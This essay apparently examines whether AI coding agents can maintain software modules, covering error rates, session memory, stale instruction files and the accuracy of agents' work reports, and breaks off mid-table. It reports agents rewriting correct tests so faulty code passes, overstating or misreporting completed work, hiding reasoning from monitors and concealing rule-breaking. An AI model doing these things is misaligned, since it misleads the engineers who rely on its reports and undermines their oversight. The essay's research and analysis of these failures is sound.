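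Assuming independence also makes the 0.36 too low, because some modules are harder than others. If the agent never errs on half of a company's modules and has an error rate of 4% on the other half, the average is still 2%, but about 56% of the modules get through 50 changes without a fault. Difficulty was uneven in BOBA-Bench, where all ten models completed the same 46 of the 280 sequences at the first attempt and none completed another 44. If failures were independent, the expected number of each would be less than one. A company could therefore give agents the easy modules, provided it can identify them in advance.

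The 0.82 also assumes that a reviewer is as likely to catch a fault in a hard change as in an easy one. When two models both failed somewhere in a sequence, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if their failures were independent. A second agent may therefore miss the same faults that the first one made. Seven of the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta tried as reviewers accepted at least 77% of wrong code. With a reviewer that catches only 20% of faults, the probability of 50 correct changes is 0.45, not much higher than with no review.

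### Why half the time is not enough

Researchers often summarise progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a human. METR's time horizon is the best-known example. This is a sensible way to compare models, since a 50% success rate is easier to measure accurately than a 99% one, but it is a very low standard for a module's owner. An owner with a 50% chance of getting each change right would have about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row. To have a 90% chance of getting 50 changes right, the owner would need to be right 99.8% of the time, after review and repairs.

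Human owners may not reach that level either. None of these studies had people work through the same sequences, so there is no human rate to compare. The developers' own changes pass all the hidden tests in BOBA-Bench, but only because Cuadron and Gupta discarded sequences where those changes failed a test. The Microsoft studies of ownership counted faults per component, not the share of an owner's changes that were correct. A company could make a fair comparison by counting how many of its engineers' and its agents' merged changes later needed a correction.

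Agents can also need a good deal of help to succeed at long tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks by OpenAI's agents needed human intervention. The success rate therefore overstates what the agents could do alone. The figure does not separate answering a question from rescuing a failed attempt. Only rescues would count against an owner, since human owners ask colleagues questions all the time. The figure also covers research tasks rather than the upkeep of one module.

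The most impressive case on the other side is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In July 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described completing the port in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the agents. This is strong evidence that agents can make a very large change quickly under a person's direction. But a port is easier to check than most maintenance, because the old program defines what the new one should do and engineers can run the two side by side. When the shop asks for receipts in a second currency, there is no earlier version to compare with. Eleven days is also too short to show how the agents would handle a year of requests and fault reports, or whether the supervising engineer could explain the Rust code to a colleague.

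## Keeping knowledge of a module from one session to the next

An agent that maintained the receipts module for a year would work in hundreds of separate sessions and start each one with no memory of the others. This is why GPT-5.6 redesigned its own decorators in BOBA-Bench. A human owner who couldn't remember previous days could still look after the module if she kept good notes, consulted them at the right moment and noticed when they were out of date. An agent depends on its project memory in the same way.

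### How an agent loses what it has learned

Suppose the shop asks an agent why some customers get two receipts. As Burke (2026) explains in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, the model behind the agent does not change while it investigates, and any continuity comes from text that the surrounding software puts back into the context window.

At the start of the session, that software loads the project memory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Claude Code looks for instruction files called CLAUDE.md and keeps a folder of notes for each project. The agent then opens files, searches the code and runs tests, and the results accumulate in the context window.

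The software eventually has to shorten this material, a step developers call compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine and starts well before the context window is full. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) found seven compaction methods in 13 open-source agents. In one widely used method, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. *CliffCompaction* (2026) instead proposes a fixed rule that mainly cuts the records of commands and their output.

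The model writes its summary before anyone can tell what the agent will need later. If the agent finds early on that the mail server takes twelve seconds to confirm a message, but nothing yet shows why this matters, the summary may leave it out. The next summary builds on the first, so the detail stays lost unless the agent finds it again. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) identifies such chains of summaries in Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and three other agents.

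In the real sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can reopen a file it has forgotten, but an instruction that a programmer typed during the session, such as "don't send test receipts to real customers", may not be recorded anywhere else.

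Information kept in an agent's context can also be out of date. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), for example, an agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

The next session starts with the code, the version history and whatever somebody wrote down.

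### What the code contains and what it leaves out

An agent starting a new session can recover a good deal by reading the code, which shows how the receipts module works, which other modules it calls and what its tests check. It can't read everything in a large project. In *STRATUM*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured Django, a framework for building websites, at 6.2 million tokens, about six times the largest context windows in use. But in the three Python projects they studied, the median bug fix changed only two files, and those files and the ones directly linked to them typically made up less than 10% of the code. An agent can therefore reread what it needs if it knows where to look.

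The version history can help with that. Sehgal and colleagues took pairs of files that developers had changed together and looked for any direct or indirect connection between them in the code. They found none for 47% of the pairs. For example, the shop's receipts and refund letters may have to show the same tax number, although neither module calls the other. An agent could learn this from the version history but not from the code.

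The code and its history may not record the reasons for a decision. The code shows that the module waits ten seconds for the mail server, but not that this limit was chosen because the old server never took longer than eight. A design the team rejected may leave no trace, so a later agent may propose it again. Many decisions also exist only as agreements among colleagues.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) isolates a decision of this last kind in a small project with two interchangeable modules for checking users' identity. The team had approved one of them, but nothing in the code showed which. One session recorded the decision, and a new session then had to choose a module. Agents without the record chose the wrong one every time, and agents with it never did. The result was the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, with five runs each,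 since a better model does not help when the answer is missing from everything it can read.

The drop was large partly because of how Muku set up the case. Agents without the record called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed wrong all five times, which would happen only about 3% of the time if they guessed at random. Presumably they all preferred the module that the team had not approved. If the team had approved the module they preferred, the record would have made no difference. The experiment shows that a single recorded sentence can prevent a mistake, but not how often real projects need one or whether the agent would find it among thousands of others.

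### Four kinds of project memory

| Kind of memory | What it might contain about the receipts module | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, usually written by people | "Store amounts as whole cents." | The team changes the code and forgets the file. |
| Notes that the agent writes | "Duplicate receipts come from the ten-second limit." | The agent saves something false, or makes a general rule of a few cases. |
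| Searches of the version history | The change that introduced the limit, with its description | The author gave no reason, or the search finds a similar change that has nothing to do with the problem. |
| Structured stores, such as a database of decisions and failures linked to files | "Rejected: sending receipts in batches. Customers complained about the delay." | The agent searches for the wrong words, or an old decision stays beside the one that replaced it. |

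Researchers have studied instruction files more than other ways of keeping knowledge between sessions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file and with an agent-generated file. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench with and without generated files. Generated files made no significant difference to success but raised costs by 20% or more. The developers' files improved success by 2.4% on average, which could be chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files.

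The files may have had little to add, because Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a precise specification. The agents therefore already had much of the information that a project's own notes might have supplied. Results on efficiency also conflict. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) compared the same tasks in the same projects with and without a file, and *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises the outcome as shorter running times and less output.

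The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study followed specific instructions well but gained nothing from general descriptions of the project. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also cites a study in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "don't rewrite unrelated code". Compaction often drops prohibitions that a programmer gives during a session, so it makes sense to put them in a file that the software loads every time.

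### Outdated instructions

Because agents follow instruction files so readily, an outdated line can do a lot of damage. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify a print command for reporting messages while every module used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then had to add a feature to each project.

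The agents followed the file in 90% of the choices where it conflicted with the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models rank their inputs. The software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that an attacker cannot take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. As a result, models give the file's description of the code more authority than the code itself, even when the description is outdated.

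Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file largely solved the problem. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever code and documentation disagreed, and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%, and Codex stopped rewriting working modules. But in all 40 projects the file was the outdated source. If a team has just decided to switch to the logging system and has changed only the file, the same sentence would probably make the agent copy the old style. The agent needs to follow whichever source reflects the team's latest decision, but the file and the code may not show which one that is.

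It is unclear how common outdated files are. Xu and Wu cite two studies. In one, of 441 company projects, developers had never modified 74% of the files after adding them. In the other, 23% of 356 public projects had files that referred to code that no longer existed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a third study, in which developers had later edited four out of five sets of instructions. In the same study, 74% of the instructions gave no reason. This omission is serious for a module's owner, who cannot tell from "wait ten seconds" alone that a new mail server makes the rule obsolete.

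Reviewers may also struggle to trace an error back to the file. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents acted on outdated instructions in two of three test cases. They cited the file before their first mistaken step in only two of 133 such runs. In *Codified Context* (2026), a developer's account of one large project, an outdated specification led an agent to calculate combat damage through a part of the program the team had already replaced. The agent's code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

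### Notes that turn experience into a bad rule

An agent's own notes can mislead it even when everything they record happened. In one experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent repaired ten failing tests over ten sessions. Each time the test really was out of date, and the agent saved a note that this was a recurring pattern. It then met a failing test that was correct. The fault was in the code, which sent a payment for review only if every sign of fraud was present, when any one sign should have been enough.

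The agent first tried to correct the function but lacked permission to edit it. In all 12 runs with such a note, it then rewrote the test to accept the faulty behaviour, so the test passed and payments with a single sign of fraud went through without review. In 12 runs without a note, it reported the bug and left the test alone.

A human owner could draw the same wrong lesson from ten similar cases, but a colleague might ask her why she had changed the test. An agent starting the next session would simply find the note and a passing test. Notes can also be false from the start, for instance if an agent records that it ran a test it did not run.

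Structured stores are meant to limit such errors by keeping each decision or failure as a separate entry that software can update or delete, but a person or a model still has to notice that an entry is wrong. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) describes two existing systems, Mem0 and Zep, that use a model to judge whether new information contradicts an old entry. It also cites STALE, a study in which leading models and memory systems often failed to detect that a later observation had invalidated an earlier memory.

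Finding a fact that is already in the context window is easier than getting the right entry there or recognising when it no longer applies. Muku placed the current definition of a payment among four misleading alternatives in up to 100,000 tokens of code, and both a strong and a weak model found it. Retrieving only the relevant fact used far less context but was no more accurate.

### Memory in the histories of real projects

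*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory helps when one task follows another in a real project, using tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through 3 to 35 tasks in the order they had arisen while one of five memory systems kept notes. It then attempted a later task with those notes. Some histories contained only related tasks, while others included unrelated ones, as a real module owner's work would.

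The researchers ran 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory and 50 that it usually solved.

| | Tasks it usually failed | Tasks it usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Success without memory | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| With notes on related tasks (average of five systems) | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| With notes on related and unrelated tasks (average) | 38.8% | 93.5% |

The 50 tasks were sampled from 211. If they were typical, notes from a mixed history would have helped the agent solve about five more of the difficult tasks but made it fail one more of the easy ones. That is a small net gain, about one percentage point over all 344 tasks, though the best system did better than the average. The notes seldom helped the agent find the right file, which it usually did without them. They mostly helped it make the right change to that file.

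Chen and colleagues also read the records of failed runs on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, and attributed 115 failures to the notes. Most often, the agent applied an earlier solution to the wrong component or stage of the program. It also reused solutions whose assumptions did not fit, changed more than the task required, or kept following its notes after evidence contradicted them.

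In another comparison, the agent received complete records of its earlier sessions instead of notes. It needed about a third fewer steps than without memory, probably because the records included failed attempts and test results that the notes left out. But it did not solve more tasks than with the best notes, and on the difficult tasks it took in 16 to 33 million tokens, compared with about 6 million.

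Sehgal and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a small experiment with an easier kind of transfer. A Claude Sonnet agent investigated eight real bugs and saved notes on their causes and on its failed attempts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, then looked for the same bugs in new sessions. With the notes, it identified the right file in 21 of 24 attempts, compared with 6 of 24 without them, and typically used less than a quarter as much input. When the researchers put the notes on all eight bugs into one store, Haiku succeeded in all eight attempts.

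Sonnet had already found the cause of every bug, so Haiku only had to find the right note and rely on it. In MemDev-Bench, the agent had to work out what an old solution implied for a new problem. A module's owner needs to do both. Recalling last month's diagnosis saves time when the same fault returns, but most requests differ from earlier ones.

### Whether documents can carry a program's theory

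In 1985 Naur argued that programming is building a theory, and that the theory exists mainly in the programmers' heads. He wrote that code and documentation had proved "insufficient as a carrier of some of the most important design ideas". If he was right, even careful notes would leave a successor without part of what the owner knew.

Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, quotes this passage and claims the opposite. Coding agents retain nothing between sessions, he argues, so the theory of a program must be outside them, and most of it is in the code. Others can then read, run and check it, which they cannot do with a theory in somebody's head.

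Burke points out that, on Naur's view, the same fact means instead that the programmer has to carry the whole theory, since the model cannot learn it. The forgetfulness of agents does not settle the matter, because it shows where a theory would have to be stored for an agent to use it, but not whether all of it can be stored there.

Monperrus has a stronger argument, which is that code can check the knowledge it contains. A test could fail if the mail server takes longer to confirm a message than the module waits. It would have exposed the cause of the duplicate receipts on the day the shop replaced the server, whereas a comment about the old server would just have become false.

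He supports this with records of his own agents' work between February and October 2026. He repeated a sample of 400 commands that agents had run to find something out. Only 109 of the repeats gave usable evidence, and in 78 of those (72%) the earlier finding still held. Tests made up about a fifth of the code that the agents kept. But of 41 projects written entirely by agents, 33 had no tests, so nothing in them would detect outdated knowledge. All of this evidence comes from one researcher's projects.

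Monperrus also concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice are not executable. They have to go into comments and documentation, which no machine checks. This supports much of Naur's argument. For example, a test that shows ten seconds is too short can't record why the team chose to resend receipts.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth believed that well-written prose could convey such reasons, and designed tools for writing programs as essays with code in them. Burke has built a similar environment for people and agents, and advises using the prose mostly for what the code does not express, such as motives and constraints. He has not yet tested whether it helps.

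Muku's test and that of Sehgal and colleagues show that text can carry a decision or a diagnosis between sessions, and even between models. This does not refute Naur, who claimed only that text fails to carry some of the most important ideas. The failures in MemDev-Bench fit his view better. The agent had a record of an earlier solution but still applied it in the wrong place, as a person might if they knew what had worked but not why.

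However, a stronger model might have made better use of the same notes, which would mean the problem was the model rather than the notes. Researchers could test this by giving the same notes to several models and to experienced programmers, and asking them to predict the effects of changes that the notes do not mention. None of these studies did that.

### A new session, a new model and a resignation

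| | New session, same model | New model | Engineer resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team loses | Whatever the last session learned and did not write down | The same, plus the old model's way of reading the notes and the team's experience of its weaknesses | Whatever she did not write down or teach anyone |
| What is left | Code, history, project memory and the same general ability | Code, history, project memory and a different general ability | Code, history, documents and the colleagues who worked with her |
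| Whether the team can ask the predecessor | Only by reading the session's log, if it kept one | It can run the old model again while that is available, but only with the same notes | Usually until she leaves, and perhaps afterwards |

A human owner's knowledge can build up for years and then be lost in a week. An agent loses its unwritten knowledge at the end of every session, so changing the model loses comparatively little more. If only the agent in one session understands a module, the module has a truck factor of one, and that session may end the same afternoon.

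A new model still brings risks, because it may interpret an old note differently or trust it more. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a memory's text survives any change of model, but some search systems depend on a particular model's numerical representation of the text. If that model changes, the team has to rebuild the index, and a search may return different entries. The experiment by Sehgal and colleagues with Sonnet and Haiku gave encouraging results for notes passed between two models from the same company, but it does not show what happens when a team replaces one company's model with another's.

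A team can test the successor the same way in all three cases, by reusing the tests of an owner's explanations, predictions and refusals and adding a request that involves a note the team has deliberately left out of date.

An agent should take the exam both with and without the project memory, since a capable model may answer many of the questions from the code alone. Before changing models, the team can also run the old and new models on the same notes.

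Agents are easier to examine than people in one respect: the team can restart them from the same point as often as it likes, while an engineer joins only once. It needs the repetitions. If an agent passes all of n runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, by the method Muku uses, is

n / (n + 3.84).

Five passes out of five are compatible with a success rate as low as 57%. The agent would have to pass 35 out of 35 to raise that lower limit to 90%.

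Written memory also has an advantage over a person's memory because the team can inspect it. The team can read every entry and look up who added it and when. It can also delete one entry and repeat the task, which it can't do with one of an engineer's beliefs. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* reports an experiment of this kind. After the researchers removed an outdated line about how to run the tests, agents used the old command in only one of 80 runs, so that error had come almost entirely from the file. After they removed another outdated line, about a procedure, agents still went to an old folder in 20 of 80 runs because they guessed its name from the structure of the code. That error came partly from the model's own assumptions.

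Reading the notes is not enough, because the rule about failing tests in *The Memory Trap* would have looked sensible to anyone who had followed the ten repairs. Tools for correcting a memory are also less developed than tools for filling one. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from bad entries.

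A team can make its own notes easier to check by recording each rule with its reason, the evidence for it and the condition that would end it. For the receipts module, an entry might read: "Wait ten seconds before resending. The mail server confirmed within eight seconds when we measured it in March. Measure again if the server changes." An agent that searched the notes for "mail server" before replacing the server would then find out what else to change.

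## Whether agents report their own work truthfully

Notes in a project memory can be no more accurate than the reports they come from. If an agent ends a session by reporting that it has fixed the duplicate receipts, the accountable engineer may merge the change because of that report, and an agent in the next session may treat it as fact. Colleagues rely on a human owner's word in the same way, so before a team gives an agent a module, it needs to know how often the agent's reports are true.

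### A sample of real reports

The most direct evidence comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). Yang, He and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from public projects whose developers had agreed to log their conversations with coding agents. They took one report from each session that had one, then removed reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435.

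One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the record of the agent's commands, and another checked the verdicts. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

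"Unfaithful" is broader than "false", because a claim that goes beyond the evidence may still be true. But a report whose doubtful claims nobody could check did not count as unfaithful, which lowers the figure. The sample also consists of early adopters working on public code, mostly with one company's models. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew on the same collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, and Claude models had produced 94.9% of the responses they annotated. Their SWE-chat sessions came from developers who joined between January and April 2026, so newer models may do better.

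### What agents get wrong in their reports

To find out what kinds of claims were unfaithful, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases from Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 sessions, which identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent did. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of those episodes. Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent then admitted that its claim was wrong or unsupported, and could classify 339 claims.

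| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show everything. The search page still asked for 100. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, though no test had isolated that component. |
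| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that its fix was live and healthy. The health check had examined the previous version. |

Some claims belong to two categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100. They cover only claims that a developer noticed and the agent conceded. Developers soon discover that a feature doesn't work, but a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for months, so overstated success may be less common among all unfaithful claims than among the claims counted here.

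### How tests can pass while the report is wrong

In one of these cases, the user wanted work added to an existing pull request:

1. The agent merged the changes and ran 225 tests, which all passed.
2. It pushed the result to a new branch in the project's main repository and reported "Done."
3. The pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's fork, which is a separate copy of the project, so it never received the work.
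4. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.
5. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request did not change.
6. It then discovered that it had been pushing to the wrong repository, sent the merge to the fork, and confirmed that the pull request now contained it without conflicts.

The merge and the test results were real, but the agent had tested only the code and had not checked its delivery, which "Done" also covered. In other cases, the agent ran the test under different conditions from those its claim described. One agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the program it had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The receipts module could fail in the same way. A test would pass with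 a simulated mail server that confirms messages at once, but the real server would still take twelve seconds and customers would still get two receipts.

Passing tests therefore support only part of a report. The engineer also needs to know which version the agent tested, under what conditions, and whether the result is where she asked for it. Yang and colleagues propose that agents report these details and anything left unchecked. For the plugin, the agent could have reported that the start-up test passed with a stand-in for the real program, and that it had not yet tried the real one. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports would help people make better decisions.

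After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of the agent's recorded time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes. These times exclude the gaps in which the agent waited for the user's next message, so they understate the time the developer lost. A false claim that went unnoticed could do much more harm if later work depended on it.

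### Checking reports automatically

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where the contents of a database show whether the agent succeeded. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. A team might ask another model to judge whether the agent succeeded, but models acting as judges in the study tended, as a hurried engineer might, to treat a long and complex series of actions as evidence of success.

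Yang and colleagues built a more careful checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the records of the preceding work, using the four categories as a guide. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

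The main measure was macro-F1. For each type of claim, unfaithful and faithful, F1 combines precision (the share of the checker's verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of such claims it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two results. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
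|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 (recall) | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| False alarms, of 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Recall matters most to an engineer deciding whether to merge. The simple question missed four in ten unfaithful claims and still scored 80% on macro-F1, because most claims were faithful and easy to classify. FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims, and about one in 30 of the claims it classified as faithful was unfaithful. It caught a false claim of "infinite scroll", which the simple question missed, for a list that loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

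The detector would also miss problems that this test did not measure. It checks claims against the records of a session, so it cannot settle a claim when those records lack the relevant facts, and the test excluded such claims. It checks only the claims an agent's report makes, so it is not designed to catch a failure that the report leaves out. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, and that nobody has tried the detector on private company code. They recommend it as an aid to a human reviewer, who should check the evidence it points to.

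### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

A team that can't check every report can start with those that claim success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents create, extend or improve other agents. They audited 61 final reports from the creation and improvement tasks against the records of the work, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agent had received.

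The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the nine contradictions had been spread at random over all 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the completion claims would have been less than 2%.

An agent's admission that it has not finished is therefore good but not conclusive evidence. By the formula used above for repeated runs, 21 out of 21 is compatible with a true rate as low as 85%. Claims of completion need more checking, particularly of whether the agent ran the version it delivered. In four of the nine cases, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

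Wang and colleagues did not count a report as wrong just because the product later failed on hidden cases, so a user would notice a higher rate of wrong reports than nine in 40. A report can be accurate about everything the agent saw even if the product doesn't do its job. The agents that the models built from scratch averaged only 11.2 points out of 100 on the hidden cases.

### Error, overstatement and deceit

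An agent makes an error when it misreads or miscounts something, like the agent that reported 14 files instead of 10. It overstates when it has done real work but claims more than the work established. It deceives only when it has information that a claim is false or unsupported and makes the claim anyway in order to mislead.

Comparing agents' reports with records of their work can reveal errors and overstatements, but not intent. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document its developer publishes on the model's abilities and risks), reports that Anthropic defines truthfulness as asserting only what one believes to be true. A log of commands does not record what a model believes, so it cannot show whether a report meets that definition.

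Some of the contradicted reports in *AgentSWE* look suspicious because the agent had already received the contrary information. Qwen3.6 reported that its research agent was validated and that every citation worked, one round after the judge had found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four declines in performance that it had noted earlier. But in the same report, DeepSeek also wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one had scored 36 and 22. That mistake made its work look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness. An agent can also lose information through compaction, or fail to use it while writing the report.

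Researchers can look for evidence of intent inside a model. *Section 4a*, by hugobowne, reports from the same system card that when Mythos Preview broke rules, researchers using such methods regularly found internal representations of concealment, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. This is closer to evidence of deceit than anything in the work records, but it concerns rule-breaking rather than ordinary work reports, and Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

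Written reasoning may also be getting less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and is better at controlling what it writes there.

Whether a false report is a mistake or a deliberate deception makes no difference to an engineer about to merge a change that does not work, but it does affect how far she can rely on a detector. Unlike a model making honest mistakes, one that meant to deceive might learn which false claims the detector misses. The detector's good record on honest mistakes would then give her false reassurance.

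### What newer models do

Developers' own tests show large improvements. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke false statements, for example about what they had done or verified. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task required an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI notes that rates in ordinary use will differ, because the coding tests used tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally include to prevent it.

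Anthropic's test gives a model the transcript of a coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss, and asks it to summarise the work. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites figures showing that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Zvi Mowshowitz also found that honesty had improved, especially in agents' work, when he reviewed an earlier system card in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

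These gains may not carry over fully to reports on real work, where an agent may also have to find the failures. In Anthropic's test, the failures are already in the transcript, so the model only has to disclose them. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository reported "Done" without first looking at the pull request, so it had seen no failure to disclose.

Tang and colleagues found that developers objected to agents less often overall, but that inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their objections. That share could have grown without inaccurate reports becoming more common, if other problems declined faster. Some outsiders also doubt OpenAI's interpretation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. For example, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

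### Training agents to report truthfully

Training may encourage agents to overstate their work. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code and answers that sound complete, because truthful reporting is harder to measure. If a judge rewards confident claims of success, training on its scores will reinforce them. Yang and colleagues cite a related case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from the judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate.

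OpenAI researchers have proposed a method called confessions. After completing a task, the model produces a second output about its conduct, and training rewards that output only for honesty. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar compare it to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The model earns a reward for confessing and keeps the reward it got for the task, even if it cheated. They argue that the reward for honesty is harder to exploit than the reward for the task, and hypothesise that the model will learn to confess as honestly as possible.

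Confession training works only if the grader can tell whether a confession is honest. That is easier when a model admits to a specific fault than when it claims there was none. One objection in the LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* is that "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the work itself. According to the same objection, confessions can help while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with, but this may not last. A confession also can't reveal a mistake the model has not noticed, such as a push to the wrong repository. Because the model keeps its reward for the task, confession training does not by itself remove an incentive to overstate success in the original report.

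Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the report separately from the work. A test could pair the same piece of work with an accurate report, an overstated one and an overly cautious one that leaves out real progress. All three should get the same credit for the work, but the accurate report should score highest for reporting. Without the cautious version, a model could score well by saying very little, because that avoids false claims. Yang and colleagues have not tried this in training, and they warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

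OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training, from the data to the grading, so its results do not show how much any one method contributed. Training for honesty may make a model worse in other ways. Mowshowitz thought Opus 4.8 had become somewhat more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, probably because Anthropic had removed some training on such instructions to avoid making the model dishonest.

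### Comparison with people

Yang and colleagues did not check reports by human engineers, so their 37% cannot be compared with a human rate. Engineers also say something is fixed before they have tried it in the right place, but the study does not show whether they do so more or less often than agents.

A company could compare how truthfully agents and engineers report their work by sampling merged pull requests from both and checking the descriptions against test results and deployment records under the same rules. The comparison would be somewhat uneven, because an agent's session can record every command it ran, while nobody records everything an engineer looked at. More of the engineers' claims would therefore be impossible to check, and counting those claims as faithful would make engineers appear more truthful than the evidence justified.

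## Keeping interfaces between modules stable

An agent can truthfully report that it changed one function and that all its tests passed, but the change can still break a module the agent never opened. That module's owner relies on the interface and probably won't see the report, so somebody has to make sure the interface keeps doing what she expects.

An interface's owner is responsible for keeping it stable. She writes down what the interface guarantees and keeps track of which modules depend on it. If a proposed change would break one of them, she refuses it or schedules it so that the dependent modules can adapt first. When two modules need different things from the same interface, she decides what it will do. Engineers can maintain such guarantees for decades. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) points out that the x86 processors of 2026 are still compatible with the instructions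 of a chip from 1978.

### A change that passes its tests and loses invoices

Suppose the online shop also sells to businesses, which pay monthly. Its orders module has a function that takes an account number and returns a list of unpaid orders. If the account doesn't exist, the function signals a "not found" error. On the last night of the month, the billing module calls this function for every business customer and turns each list into an invoice.

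Some of billing's account numbers are out of date because customers have merged with other companies. When the billing module gets the error, it adds the customer to a list for a clerk, who looks up the new number and sends the invoice by hand.

A manager then asks an agent to stop the shop's account page from showing an ugly error message. The agent makes the function return an empty list when it can't find an account. It rewrites the test that expected an error, and all the orders module's tests pass. At the end of the month, the billing module gets an empty list for each outdated number and creates no invoice. The clerk's list is empty too, so nobody notices until the accountant finds money missing.

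| Part of the promise | Where the team had recorded it | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
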